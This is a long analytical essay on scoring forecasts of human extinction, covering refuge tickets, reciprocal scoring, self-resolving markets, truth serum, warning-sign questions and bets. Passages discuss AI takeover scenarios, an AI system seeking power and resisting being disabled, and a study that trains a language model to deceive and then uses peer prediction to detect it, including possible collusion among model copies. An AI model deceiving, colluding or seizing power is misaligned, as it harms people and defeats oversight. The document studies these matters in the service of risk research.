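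(Hanson also had a remedy for holders who could not reach the refuge in time. The organisers would sell several tickets of different priority for each place and add up their prices.)

### Disasters against which a shelter is useless

The indicator measures danger only to the extent that the refuge reduces it. If a disaster would kill everyone in both buildings, buyers have no reason to pay more for the refuge, however likely they think the disaster is. Hanson's 2007 chapter discusses a possible "hard cutoff", where survival depends on the strength of the disaster and hardly at all on how well protected a person is. In that case, either many people survive or nobody does, and the price of refuge tickets would reveal little about extinction.

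The risk of extinction before the ticket's date doesn't affect the indicator either, for the reason Andrews and Farboodi give for bonds. If traders think humanity has a 50% chance of dying out before 2040, they will pay half as much for a week in 2040 at either building, so the ratio of the two prices will stay the same. The price of the resort ticket alone would fall, but higher interest rates could also cause that. At best, the indicator reflects the chance of a disaster that a shelter helps against, given that people are still alive to use it.

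A refuge can also save its occupants without saving humanity. Hanson assumes that about a hundred people must survive close together for humanity to recover, and the refuge in the mine holds eighty. A buyer who wants to live out her life would still pay for a place. Hanson suggested building refuges of different strengths and comparing their prices to distinguish moderate disasters from extreme ones.

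For an AI takeover, the main problem is that an AI system capable of defeating humanity could presumably find a shelter and open it or cut off its air. If it took control without killing anyone, people would have no reason to seal the doors. The tickets could still reflect some dangers from AI, such as an engineered pandemic that the refuge could keep out. But then a policy that made a pandemic less likely and a takeover more likely could look safer than it was. Suppose that the weekly chance of a pandemic is 2 in 5,000 under one policy and 1 in 5,000 under another, while the chance of a takeover is 1 in 5,000 under the first and 4 in 5,000 under the second. With the values used above, switching from the first policy to the second lowers the indicator from 3 to 2, although the total risk rises from 3 in 5,000 to 5 in 5,000.

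## Can forecasters be scored against one another instead of against the event?

Bond yields and refuge tickets respond to many things besides the danger of extinction. A scorer could instead ask people for the probability directly and grade each answer against other people's answers, a method economists call peer prediction. The scorer can pay everyone within days, so forecasters have no reason to wonder whether they will survive to collect or whether the money will keep its value. But the event no longer affects the score, so a whole group can get top scores and still be wrong.

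### What agreement rewards

In 2004 Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built a game in which two players, unable to communicate, saw the same picture and scored if they typed the same word. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, uses the game to show the weakness of rewarding agreement. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species.

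The same problem arises with probabilities. Suppose the scorer uses the Brier rule but replaces the outcome with another forecaster's report m, so the penalty for reporting r is (r − m)². A forecaster then minimizes her expected penalty by reporting the value she expects m to have. If she gives extinction a 20% chance but expects the other forecaster to say 2%, her best report is 2%. Any two forecasters who report the same probability get perfect scores, whether they both say 0% or both say 90%.

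Forecasters who are scored on how closely they match a colleague's report have a reason to misreport their beliefs, even if the colleague is honest. Suppose everyone starts by giving an AI takeover this century a 10% chance. Each forecaster then privately studies a different piece of evidence, which has a 60% chance of looking alarming if a takeover is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. A forecaster who finds alarming evidence should raise her probability to 25%, and one who finds reassuring evidence should lower hers to 5.3%. But the alarmed forecaster thinks a colleague has only a 30% chance of having found alarming evidence too. She therefore expects an honest colleague to report 11.2% on average, so her best report is also 11.2%. If her colleague makes the same calculation, her best report falls to 10.1%. As they keep adjusting to each other, everyone ends up reporting 10%, their estimate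 before seeing any evidence.

Scorers can avoid this on many questions by checking a few answers. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when a check is unlikely, as long as it is possible. A scorer who wants honest forecasts of whether ten psychology experiments will replicate could repeat one of them, chosen at random. On a question about extinction, however, a check can only find that extinction has not happened, which brings back the incentive to report zero.

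### Two panels and one honest forecaster

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tried to design a contest in which forecasters can best match one another by working honestly on the question. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two panels that cannot communicate with each other. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other panel, and a smaller squared distance between her forecast and that median earns her a larger prize. Members of the same panel can share information and argue. If each expects the other panel to study the question carefully, she can best predict its answer by doing the same.

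A forecaster who is scored against others might expect them to report something other than their best estimates. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a large prize if all three give the same answer and nothing otherwise. Agreeing on any one of these answers is an equilibrium, because none of them would gain by changing their answer alone.

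To rule out the first two equilibria, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always does the serious work and that Bob and Charlie know someone in the group does, though they need not know who. They also assume that everyone who does the work expects the others who do it to reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by saying 500 million.

This argument depends on the all-or-nothing prize, which lets Anna spoil any agreement on a lazy answer. She can't do this in the two-panel contest. If she sits on a panel of twelve and the other eleven say zero, the median is zero, and members of the other panel do best to say zero too. The actual design therefore works only if forecasters expect most of the other panel to do serious work, which is a stronger assumption than expecting one forecaster to be honest.

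In a second model in the same paper, forecasters also care to some extent about being right. Each then reports a weighted average of her own estimate and the answer she expects from the others. Forecasters in this model share no starting point, so each expects the others' average to match her own estimate, and the weights make no difference. In the takeover example, they do share one. If everybody cares equally about the truth and the prize, a forecaster who believes 25% will report about 18%, roughly halfway between her belief and what she would report if everybody cared only about the prize.

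### What the experiments tested

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 online participants, after excluding 195 who had rushed, failed attention checks or given impossible answers. The participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid cases in New York, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. The researchers told one group that the five people with the best Brier scores would each win $100. They told another group that the same prizes would go to the five people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, people with the best records in earlier tournaments. The control group could win only by lottery.

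The table gives each group's median error on a scale where zero is the controls' average and lower is better. The controls' median is below zero because a few very poor forecasts raised their average. The third column uses each person's central estimate, and the fourth uses all five points of the range they gave.

| Group | People | Error of central estimate | Error over the whole range | Minutes spent |
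|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On central estimates, the reciprocal-scoring and Brier-scoring groups were statistically indistinguishable, and both did better than the unscored controls. Over the whole range, reciprocal scoring did worse than Brier scoring (p = 0.03) but still better than no scoring. The weaker result matters for extinction because forecasts of rare disasters concern the edge of what people think possible.

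Participants in the experiment predicted the forecasts of superforecasters, who were not predicting them in return. The researchers scored the superforecasters against real outcomes, so the superforecasters had an ordinary reason to be accurate. Lehmann notes that participants may have expected the superforecasters to be close to the truth and much better than themselves, which would have given participants more reason to be honest than a panel of equals would. Every question also had an answer within a month. The study therefore supports paying amateurs to predict experts who already have a reason to be right, but experts forecasting extinction have no such reason.

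The second study did use two panels. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid with and without policies such as a mask mandate. The teams could not communicate, yet they ranked the policies' effects on deaths in 2020 in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Nobody can check those rankings directly, because most of the policies were never adopted in the form described. But the forecasters also predicted total Covid deaths for 2020. Their pooled median was about 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000, close to the top quarter of the range they had given. Agreement between independent panels shows that they read the evidence similarly, but they would also agree if the evidence misled them all.

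In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 respondents said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, with an average difference of about 15%. A difference of that size would barely matter for forecasts of extinction, where respected estimates differ by a factor of six. But these forecasters knew the death toll would soon be public, and some may have cared how their forecasts would look.

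### Shared habits, secrets and friends on the other panel

A forecaster who thinks the other panel is too optimistic will expect to score best by reporting the optimistic number herself. Karger and colleagues answer that organisers should choose people who have proved well calibrated on many kinds of question, so that nobody has grounds to expect a bias. This is a good answer for elections or economic growth, but such a record is weak evidence for forecasts of extinction. Forecasters used to the incentives on sites like Metaculus may also share a habit of giving low numbers. If each panel expects the other to stay near Metaculus's 1%, its members will expect to score best by staying there too, even though the original incentive to give low numbers is gone.

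Private information raises a different problem. Someone who has read an important article in an obscure language gains by ignoring it if the other panel will not have seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other panel has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. But this depends heavily on the 10% figure. An employee of an AI developer may know the result of a secret safety test that each outsider has a one in a thousand chance of learning. A panel of 50 outsiders then has a 95% chance of missing it, so she gains by leaving it out of her forecast. The same applies to an unusual argument that she finds convincing but expects others to reject.

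Organisers can do more about laziness and cheating. They can require visible contributions to team discussions, give separate prizes for well-argued explanations, and recruit people who value their reputations. To stop friends on opposite panels from agreeing on a number, they can keep membership anonymous, watch how people reason, or use more than two panels. These measures make a secret agreement harder to arrange, but they don't prevent a tacit one, where everybody settles on a number because it is well known.

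Laboratory evidence suggests that people do find such agreements. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than the truth, while workers on a flat fee reported more honestly. The game was unusually easy to exploit because players could see the possible payments and learn over many rounds. Telling the truth also took no effort, which favoured the flat fee. Forecasting extinction takes effort, so a flat fee might do worse there, but it gives nobody a reason to imitate the crowd.

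### The tournament of 2022

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed using reciprocal scoring for existential risk. Forecasters would learn within days how well they had predicted another team's view of, say, engineered pandemics over the next 25 years, and could improve with practice. The paper calls such comparisons a silver standard, below the gold standard of real outcomes, and recommends trusting them only if they reduce random variation or systematic bias in the estimates, or help predict events that can be checked. It also recommends "shadowing", where forecasters give their own probability for an event and separately predict what the best forecasters will say.

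The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, scored forecasters against one another. Superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI and biosecurity gave their own probabilities and predicted one another's. The median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Participants argued for months, with prizes for persuasive explanations, but the gap between the two groups barely narrowed.

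The experts and superforecasters worked on the question for months and still differed by a factor of six. This is a problem for the theory of reciprocal scoring, which assumes that people who do serious work expect one another to reach the same answer. If an organiser pays an expert to predict the superforecasters, her best report is near 1%, and if he pays her to predict other experts, it is near 6%. His choice of panel therefore largely determines the number he gets. If he asks separately for her own probability, she doesn't have to choose between reporting her belief and winning the prize, but a reward for predicting others cannot by itself make her take care over her own number.

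In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, compared its short-term forecasts with the outcomes. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did so that July. Anyone who had predicted the superforecasters' 2.3% exactly would have received a perfect reciprocal score but a Brier penalty of 0.95. The institute found no clear relation between people's short-term accuracy and their views on extinction, so the comparison does not settle whether 1% or 6% is the better estimate, but it weakens the assumption that panels with good records will be free of shared bias on AI.

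### A market that pays on its own last price

Reciprocal scoring discourages forecasters from using private evidence, because the other panel may not have it. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, avoid this by comparing each forecaster with someone who has seen her report and many others. In their market, forecasters arrive one at a time, and each sees all the earlier reports before giving a probability. After every report, a random draw decides whether the market stops. When it stops, the last report serves as the answer, and earlier forecasters earn money if they moved the probability towards it.

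Suppose the market stands at 10% and a trader moves it to 25%. If the last report is R, her payment is

R · ln(0.25/0.10) + (1 − R) · ln(0.75/0.90),

multiplied by a stake of, say, 100 dollars. If the last report is 40%, she earns $25.71. If it is 5%, she loses $12.74. She breaks even at 16.6%. Had she left the price at 10%, she would have earned nothing in any case. The formula is the logarithmic score with the last report in place of the outcome, minus the score of the trader before her. Her expected payment is therefore highest if she reports the average value she expects R to take.

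The average a forecaster expects for the last trader's report can equal her own belief even when the average she expects for a single colleague's report does not. In the takeover example, a forecaster with alarming evidence believes 25% but expects one colleague to say 11.2%. If the last trader has seen dozens of separate pieces of evidence, that trader will report close to 100% if a takeover is coming and close to 0% if it isn't. The forecaster thinks the first case has a 25% chance, so she expects the last report to average about 25%, and her best report is 25%, as it would be if she were scored against the event itself.

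A trader might still exaggerate her evidence to push later traders towards certainty and influence the last report, because the payment formula rewards confident agreement more than uncertain agreement. Srinivasan and colleagues limit this by giving the last k traders a flat fee. Anyone who receives a score is then at least k steps from the end, where later evidence has mostly overridden her influence. Because the stop is random, no trader knows in advance whether she will be among the last k. With k = 10 and a 1 in 60 chance of stopping after each report, a trader has about an 85% chance of receiving a score.

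Their theorem gives a value of k that guarantees honesty if everyone else is honest, and for the evidence in the takeover example that value is 23. With weaker evidence, which looks alarming 30% of the time before a takeover and 20% of the time otherwise, the guarantee requires more than 660 later traders. Fewer might be enough, since the theorem gives a safe number and not the smallest one. Some of Manifold's markets on AI disasters have had seven traders, and Dillard's has had 814.

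### Why the last trader knows too little about extinction

The theorem assumes that traders start from the same prior and reason perfectly, and that each knows this about the others. It also assumes that their evidence is independent given the outcome, so someone who knew whether the event would happen could learn nothing about one trader's evidence from another's. Proofs that traders report honestly in ordinary prediction markets need similar assumptions. But an ordinary market eventually pays on the outcome, so its final payment is correct even if the assumptions are wrong. In a self-resolving market, only the assumptions connect the last report to the event.

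Independence is the harder condition to meet for extinction. If it held, and each trader brought at least some minimum amount of information, a large enough crowd would become almost certain whether humanity will die out this century. No crowd could know that today, because much of the answer depends on decisions that nobody has made yet. Forecasters also read the same papers about the same AI systems, so the thousandth trader would mostly bring evidence that earlier traders had already supplied.

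A weaker version might still work if the traders' evidence is independent given the level of risk, even if nobody can know the outcome. Later traders would then settle on a risk level such as 8%, and an early trader might still do best by reporting her belief. The theorem doesn't cover this case, and traders would still need to agree on how to interpret the evidence. Two groups that still disagree about extinction after months of argument probably don't share a prior.

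Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that their market has other equilibria. Traders might all repeat the current price, but then everyone earns zero because nobody improves on anyone else's report, so they have a reason to prefer honest trading. That reason is weaker if traders expect copying but can still choose the price that gets copied. Suppose the market stands at 10% and a trader expects everyone after her to repeat her price. She earns $176 on the same stake by moving it to 90%, and more by going higher. Traders who know they have little evidence of their own may well copy, so an early trader could profit from a false alarm.

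Two small trials have tested markets of this general kind. In a trial by Ahlstrom-Vij, described by Lehmann, participants estimated the share of black balls in an urn after seeing some draws. Markets that paid on their own closing price were as accurate as markets that paid on the truth. But few participants passed the comprehension check, so many may not have known which kind of market they were in. An urn also suits the theory far better than extinction does, because each draw is independent evidence about a quantity the experimenter knows. In the other trial, by Slamka and colleagues with 78 participants, the self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary market, and did no better than chance on yes/no questions. Srinivasan and colleagues call empirical tests the most important next step.

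### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

In 2004, the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed Bayesian truth serum, another way to protect unpopular beliefs. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts how everyone else will answer. The scorer rewards accurate predictions and gives a bonus to anyone whose answer turns out to be more common than people predicted.

Suppose people are asked whether the chance of extinction this century is above 5%. On average (using the geometric mean), they predict that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. Each yes then scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and each no scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22, even though most people answered no. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about others'. Someone who thinks the risk is high expects more people to share that view than someone who thinks it is low would, so she also expects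 the average prediction to be too low and yes to get a positive score.

This solves the problem of the Iberian lynx, because a minority can earn more than a majority. But it requires a large group with a common prior, and it produces categorical answers when a scorer may want a probability. Like the other methods, it rewards people for sincere false beliefs if enough others share them. Lehmann cites a study by Zhou and colleagues that applied it to experts' long-term forecasts of energy prices. Experts who expected Australian oil prices to rise by 11% to 25% scored high, as did those who expected 51% or more, but those who expected 26% to 50% scored below zero. No belief about future prices could explain that pattern, so the method's assumptions probably did not hold.

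In most experiments on the truth serum, researchers did not explain it to participants. They told them that honesty would earn the most, and people then usually became more honest. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method, because the promise has its effect whether or not the researchers compute the scores. The promise is true only if everybody else is honest and the theory's assumptions hold, which experienced forecasters who read the rules would soon find out.

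A newer method, peer betting, has been tested more directly. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), whose work Lehmann reviews, asked participants to guess which of two boxes of marbles the experimenter had chosen. Participants could draw a marble from the chosen box each time they completed a tedious, unpaid task. Those paid according to bets on other people's guesses completed more tasks than those paid a flat fee, but fewer than those paid according to bets on the actual box. Scoring people against one another can therefore motivate some effort, though less than scoring them against the actual outcome. In a separate study, a closely related market made people no more truthful than just asking them.

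Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms and found the evidence for them "sparse and weak". He does not yet recommend using them in policy, business or science. He argues that, for questions without a checkable answer, they should be compared with simply asking people, which often works well. A survey about extinction gives forecasters no reward for care, but also none for hiding an unusual opinion.

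### Language models as peers

Peer prediction is easier to test on language models because researchers can train them directly on the score without having to explain it. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) did this in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, using three roles. Two models, the source and the target, answer the same question. A third, the expert, estimates how likely the target's answer is before and after seeing the source's answer. The source's score is the logarithm of the second estimate minus the logarithm of the first. If its answer raises the estimate from 30% to 60%, it scores ln 2, or about 0.69. An answer that everyone could have guessed scores zero because it doesn't change the expert's estimate.

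The researchers first trained the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then generated answers to questions on mathematics, science, law and other subjects, scored them by peer prediction, and trained the model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. The expert had only 135 million parameters and never saw the correct answers. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and did better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly.

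Qiu and colleagues also found that peer prediction scores distinguished honest from deceptive models better as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and still worked when participants were more than 100 times its size. Models that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. A clever argument can fool a weak judge that has to decide whether the argument is right, whereas the expert in peer prediction only has to assess whether one answer helps predict another.

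These results concern questions with known answers. Models that solve an equation correctly agree because it has one solution, while deceptive models can give many different wrong answers. In the main training experiment, only one of the four participants was instructed to deceive, so honest answers were also the best guide to what the others would say. Competent models will not independently arrive at the same probability of extinction. If they agree on one, it may be because they have read the same forecasts.

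The scoring formula doesn't distinguish between these causes. Suppose the source and target models both learned from the same web pages to give extinction a 30% chance, and the expert initially assigns a 10% probability to the target answering "30%". After the source gives that answer, the expert raises this probability to 60%, and the source scores ln 6, or 1.79. It gets this score whether 30% is a sound estimate or a mistake that both models picked up in training.

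Similar training helps with one part of the theory and harms another. Under the basic theorem, honesty is an equilibrium if all the models share a prior, and models trained on the same data come closer to sharing one than people do. But the more they share, the weaker their agreement is as evidence about the world. A second theorem drops the shared prior and requires a large and varied population instead. For a question with four possible answers, suppose that neither evidence nor differences between priors can change a probability by more than a factor of about 2.7. To be 95% confident that a participant gains less than 0.1 by lying, the theorem's formula requires nearly 1,500 participants and as many experts, with priors drawn independently from one population. Copies of a few models from a few developers would not meet the independence condition, however many copies a scorer ran.

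Both theorems also cover only the case where one model lies and the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues leave collusion to further research. Human forecasters on separate panels need a message or a well-known number to coordinate, but copies of one model may not, because each can predict the others' answers by working out its own.

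## Can earlier events stand in for the final one?

A scorer who grades forecasters against one another doesn't check their forecasts against the event itself. With a proxy question, about an earlier or milder event that people can expect to survive, the scorer can check forecasts against the outcome of that event. An ordinary scoring rule then rewards honest forecasts of the proxy event, but the scorer still has to work out what those forecasts imply about extinction.

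### Near misses

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* that a market on existential risks would do a poor job of correcting traders' mistakes even if winners could collect their winnings. (Futarchy is Hanson's proposal to choose policies by betting on their results.) Someone who overrates the risk and bets on it gradually loses her money. Someone who underrates it suffers only if the disaster happens, and then only in special cases, such as when the guards at a refuge honour tickets for entry and people without one fare worse.

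Suppose two traders start with equal wealth in a market that can always pay winning bets. One puts the yearly risk of disaster at 2% and the other at 0.1%, and each bets the amount she expects to make her wealth grow fastest. After fifty years without a disaster, the first trader holds 28% of their combined money, and the market price has fallen from 1.05% to 0.63%. Even if she is right about the risk, there is a 36% chance of fifty years without a disaster. The fall in price is rational, since anyone who had trusted both figures equally should lower her estimate by the same amount, but it would take the disaster to prove the first trader right.

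Armstrong suggests a market in near misses, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war involving nuclear powers, or an accident with nuclear or biological technology. People survive these events and they recur, so traders lose money whether they overestimate or underestimate the risk. Suppose two traders disagree about the risk of disaster but agree that near misses are 20 times as common as disasters. If one expects four near misses in a decade and the other expects 0.2, ten years will usually show who is closer.

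But the traders may disagree about that ratio. If the second trader thinks near misses are 400 times as common as disasters, she also expects four in a decade, and the market can't distinguish the two views. For meteors, the ratio can be estimated from geometry. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so a circle of that radius has about 3,600 times the area of the Earth's disc, and roughly that many objects should pass through it for each one that hits the Earth. Nobody can do a similar calculation for wars. If two nuclear powers fight without using their nuclear weapons, one observer may conclude that they nearly used them and another that restraint works.

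### Warning signs chosen by experts

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better warning signs by interviewing 21 experts, most of whom worked on risks from AI, and three superforecasters. In an hour-long interview, each person first gave a probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. They then named events that would raise this probability a lot, usually one for each of three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. They had to consider each event at least 10% likely. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions. They had offered $1,000 for an interview that led to one of the most valuable questions.

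To measure a question's value, they took three numbers from each forecaster: her probability c that the event will happen, her current probability u of extinction, and her probability u1 of extinction if the event happens. Her probability if it does not happen, u0, follows from these, because c · u1 + (1 − c) · u0 must equal u. The value of information is

c · D(u1, u) + (1 − c) · D(u0, u),

where D(a, b) = a · ln(a/b) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). If she has come to believe a, D(a, b) is the logarithmic score she expects to gain by reporting a instead of b. The whole sum is therefore the gain she expects from learning the answer before she forecasts extinction. The researchers divided it by the gain she would expect from learning whether extinction itself will happen, so a question that settled the matter would score 100%.

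One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of parts of ordinary life by 2030, and said this would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The formula gives this question a value of 25%. The value is high even though the event is unlikely because half of the forecaster's total extinction risk lay in worlds where the event happened (0.5% of 10% is 0.05%).

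After a quick pass through all 75 questions, eight superforecasters spent about twenty minutes on each question in a shorter list. Eleven experts who were worried about AI each answered some of the same questions. The table gives average probabilities and values for six of the highest-scoring events. The experts did not see the question about the event in the first row.

| Event | Superforecasters: probability | Superforecasters: value | Experts: probability | Experts: value |
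|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people without anyone intending it, and the response hardly reduces the risk of a repeat | 6% | 6.3% | – | – |
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from their money, voting, travel, the internet, or some housing or jobs | 16% | 3.6% | 37% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 33% | 1.7% | 17% | 0.6% |
| By 2050, developers try to disable an expensive AI system that has sought power | 38% | 1.6% | 54% | 3.0% |
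| By 2070, spending on AI is high, experts find it very hard to align, and politicians pay too little attention | 38% | 0.5% | 19% | 10.2% |
| By 2070, no AGI exists that passes tests of alignment (acting as people intend) | 34% | 0.4% | 46% | 14.7% |

The ranking is fragile. The superforecaster who answered 25% accounts for most of the 3.6% in the second row, and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Four to six experts answered each question, and neither group showed a statistically significant difference between any two questions. The evidence for the interview method is stronger. On average, the superforecasters rated the questions due by 2030 as nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting sites (p = 0.025). A large difference is unsurprising, because those sites do not select questions for how informative they are about extinction. Even so, the best question would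 remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty and 15% of the experts'.

A proxy question can also have the same defect as the question it replaces. The event in the first row requires a panel of experts to judge the world's response within two years of the deaths. Suppose a forecaster gives such a disaster a 10% chance and thinks that in half of these cases everyone will be dead before the panel meets. She then expects a recorded yes 5% of the time and a recorded no 90% of the time, so her best report is 5/95, or 5.3%.

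### From the warning sign back to extinction

An honest forecast of a warning sign gives the scorer c, but a probability of extinction also requires u1 and u0. The experts and superforecasters differ mainly on those two. The experts gave extinction from AI an average probability of 16.8% and the superforecasters 0.25%, a ratio of 67. Their averages for AI systems shutting people out of ordinary life were 37% and 16%, a ratio of just over two. The ratio was 1.4 for the attempt to disable a power-seeking system. A scorer could therefore establish exactly which group forecasts these earlier events better and still leave nearly all of the disagreement about extinction unresolved. The superforecasters knew the other side's arguments because they had taken part in the debates among 22 people with opposing views described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration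 on AI risk*.

The same event can raise the experts' forecast and lower the superforecasters'. If no aligned AGI exists by 2070, the experts would multiply their probability of extinction by 1.5 on average, and the superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that nobody had built AGI of any kind.

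Scoring u1 directly brings back the incentive to report zero. The question series that accompanies Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast extinction from AI, four warning signs, and extinction given each sign. The researchers paid their own participants a fixed sum for completing the survey instead of scoring their forecasts, so the payment rewarded neither honesty nor dishonesty. Forecasters found the task hard, and their first numbers often implied that extinction together with a warning sign was more likely than extinction with or without it.

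The researchers propose asking the same people again once the 2030 questions have resolved, to see whether they change their minds as they predicted. This would test consistency. If someone who had expected to move from 0.1% to 10% moved only to 1%, she would have misjudged her own reaction, but this wouldn't show which figure was closer to the truth.

A scorer could also use early events only to decide whose extinction forecasts to trust. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviewed the outcomes of 38 questions from the 2022 tournament and found that neither the experts nor the superforecasters were more accurate.

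Danger can also come without warning signs. Seven of the superforecasters estimated the risk for every combination of four signs: the disasters in the first two rows of the table, the attempt to disable a power-seeking system, and a judgement by experts that pathogens capable of causing extinction will become feasible and cheap. They put the risk at 10.7 times their current average if all four occurred, and still at about 30% of that average if none did.

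### Bets on laws and growth

Some people who fear extinction would rather bet on measures that might prevent it, such as a moratorium on data centres or an agreement between the United States and China, because they would win in worlds where they expect to live longer and enjoy the money. But this difference in survival also distorts the price. Suppose someone gives a moratorium a 20% chance of passing, and thinks she has a 90% chance of surviving if it passes and a 50% chance if it doesn't. If money matters to her only if she survives, her best report is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.40) = 31%.

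The distortion could also go the other way. A very good law might lead to a world so rich that money hardly matters, and someone who wants to spend her winnings on safety might need them most if the law narrowly failed. An observer who doesn't know which case applies can't work back from 31% to 20%, let alone to her probability of extinction. The bet also gives her a reason to campaign for the law and her opponent a reason to campaign against it.

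Other bets concern the size of the world economy. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes Caplan's bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if inflation-adjusted world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise, Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky chose two opposite outcomes because he expects AI to change the economy drastically but is unsure whether for better or worse.

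If a dollar is worth the same to Karnofsky in every outcome, the bet favours him when he gives the two extremes a combined probability above 16.7%. But suppose his spending rises and falls in proportion to world output, and the value of an extra dollar to him is inversely proportional to his spending. If the only extreme he expects is a fourfold boom, his break-even probability is 44%, because his winnings would be worth a quarter as much to him. If the only extreme he expects is a halving of output, it is 9%. His acceptance is therefore weak evidence about the chance of a collapse, and no evidence about the chance of extinction, because the bet is void if either man dies before it is settled.

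Joshua Fox, in *Bets on an Extreme Future*, describes a bet with Hanson on whether the first AI systems to control more computing power than people do will be emulations of human brains. The loser owes whatever $3,000 invested in stock funds is worth by then, and the bet is void if its terms no longer make much sense. Fox also suggests betting on milestones, such as a parliamentary debate about an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing improvement in AI), or on trends, such as the price of computing power. He warns that these trends may have little to do with extreme outcomes. A parliamentary debate would likewise show that politicians took the danger seriously without showing whether they were right.

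### Paying on a later forecast

Fox's other idea is to bet on how people will bet when they are closer to the event and know more about it. He calls this indirect and imperfect, but possibly the best method available. Its clear advantage over warning signs is that the later forecast concerns extinction itself, so the scorer doesn't need a separate estimate of u1.

*Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) gives the exact condition under which such a payment rewards honesty. The paper replaces the outcome in the Brier rule with a proxy, any number between 0 and 1 that becomes available sooner. As when the scorer uses a colleague's report, a forecaster does best by reporting the average value she expects the proxy to take. The rule is therefore strictly proper if and only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning, for example, that it averages 10% whenever the true probability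 is 10%. Individual values of the proxy don't have to match the true probability, since the outcome itself is unbiased even though it is always 0 or 1.

One study tested scoring forecasts against a proxy instead of the real outcome, using 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament for forecasting world politics. The proxy was the average forecast, pushed away from 50% because people who each hold part of the evidence tend to be too cautious. With 30 questions, real outcomes identified the better of two forecasters about 82% of the time, and the proxy about 73%. With four or fewer, the proxy did slightly better, because single outcomes involve so much luck.

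This success doesn't extend to forecasts of extinction. The adjustment that Witkowski and colleagues used moves the average forecast away from 50%, so it turns 70% into 84% and 2% into 0.04%. Lowering the extinction forecast this way would be appropriate only if the forecasters each had different evidence for safety. The method is also a form of peer prediction, because it scores forecasts against others made at the same time. Scoring them against a later forecast by better-informed people is more promising. Today's forecaster can expect that later forecast to match her own belief on average if the later forecasters share her starting point and reason well, as with the last report in a self-resolving market.

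### What happens before the review

That argument assumes that somebody will be there to make the later forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction by 2100, made up of a 6% chance that it happens without warning before 2050 and a 4% chance that it happens after. The scorer will pay her in 2050 by comparing her forecast with the probability that a panel of reviewers gives then. The reviewers have a 94% chance of being alive to give one, so if they are rational, their forecast should average 4/94, or about 4.3%. She is paid only if the review takes place, so her best report is also about 4.3%, instead of the 10% she believes.

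In general, let p be the total risk, e the chance of extinction before the review, and m the average figure that she expects from surviving reviewers. Extinction either comes before the review or it doesn't, so

p = e + (1 − e) · m, and m = (p − e) / (1 − e).

The gap between p and m is e · (1 − p) / (1 − e), which is 5.7 percentage points in the example. Because m is a probability conditional on survival, it averages 4.3% when the true probability is 10%, so it fails the condition for a proper proxy. Wiser reviewers would not help, since 4.3% is the correct probability given survival.

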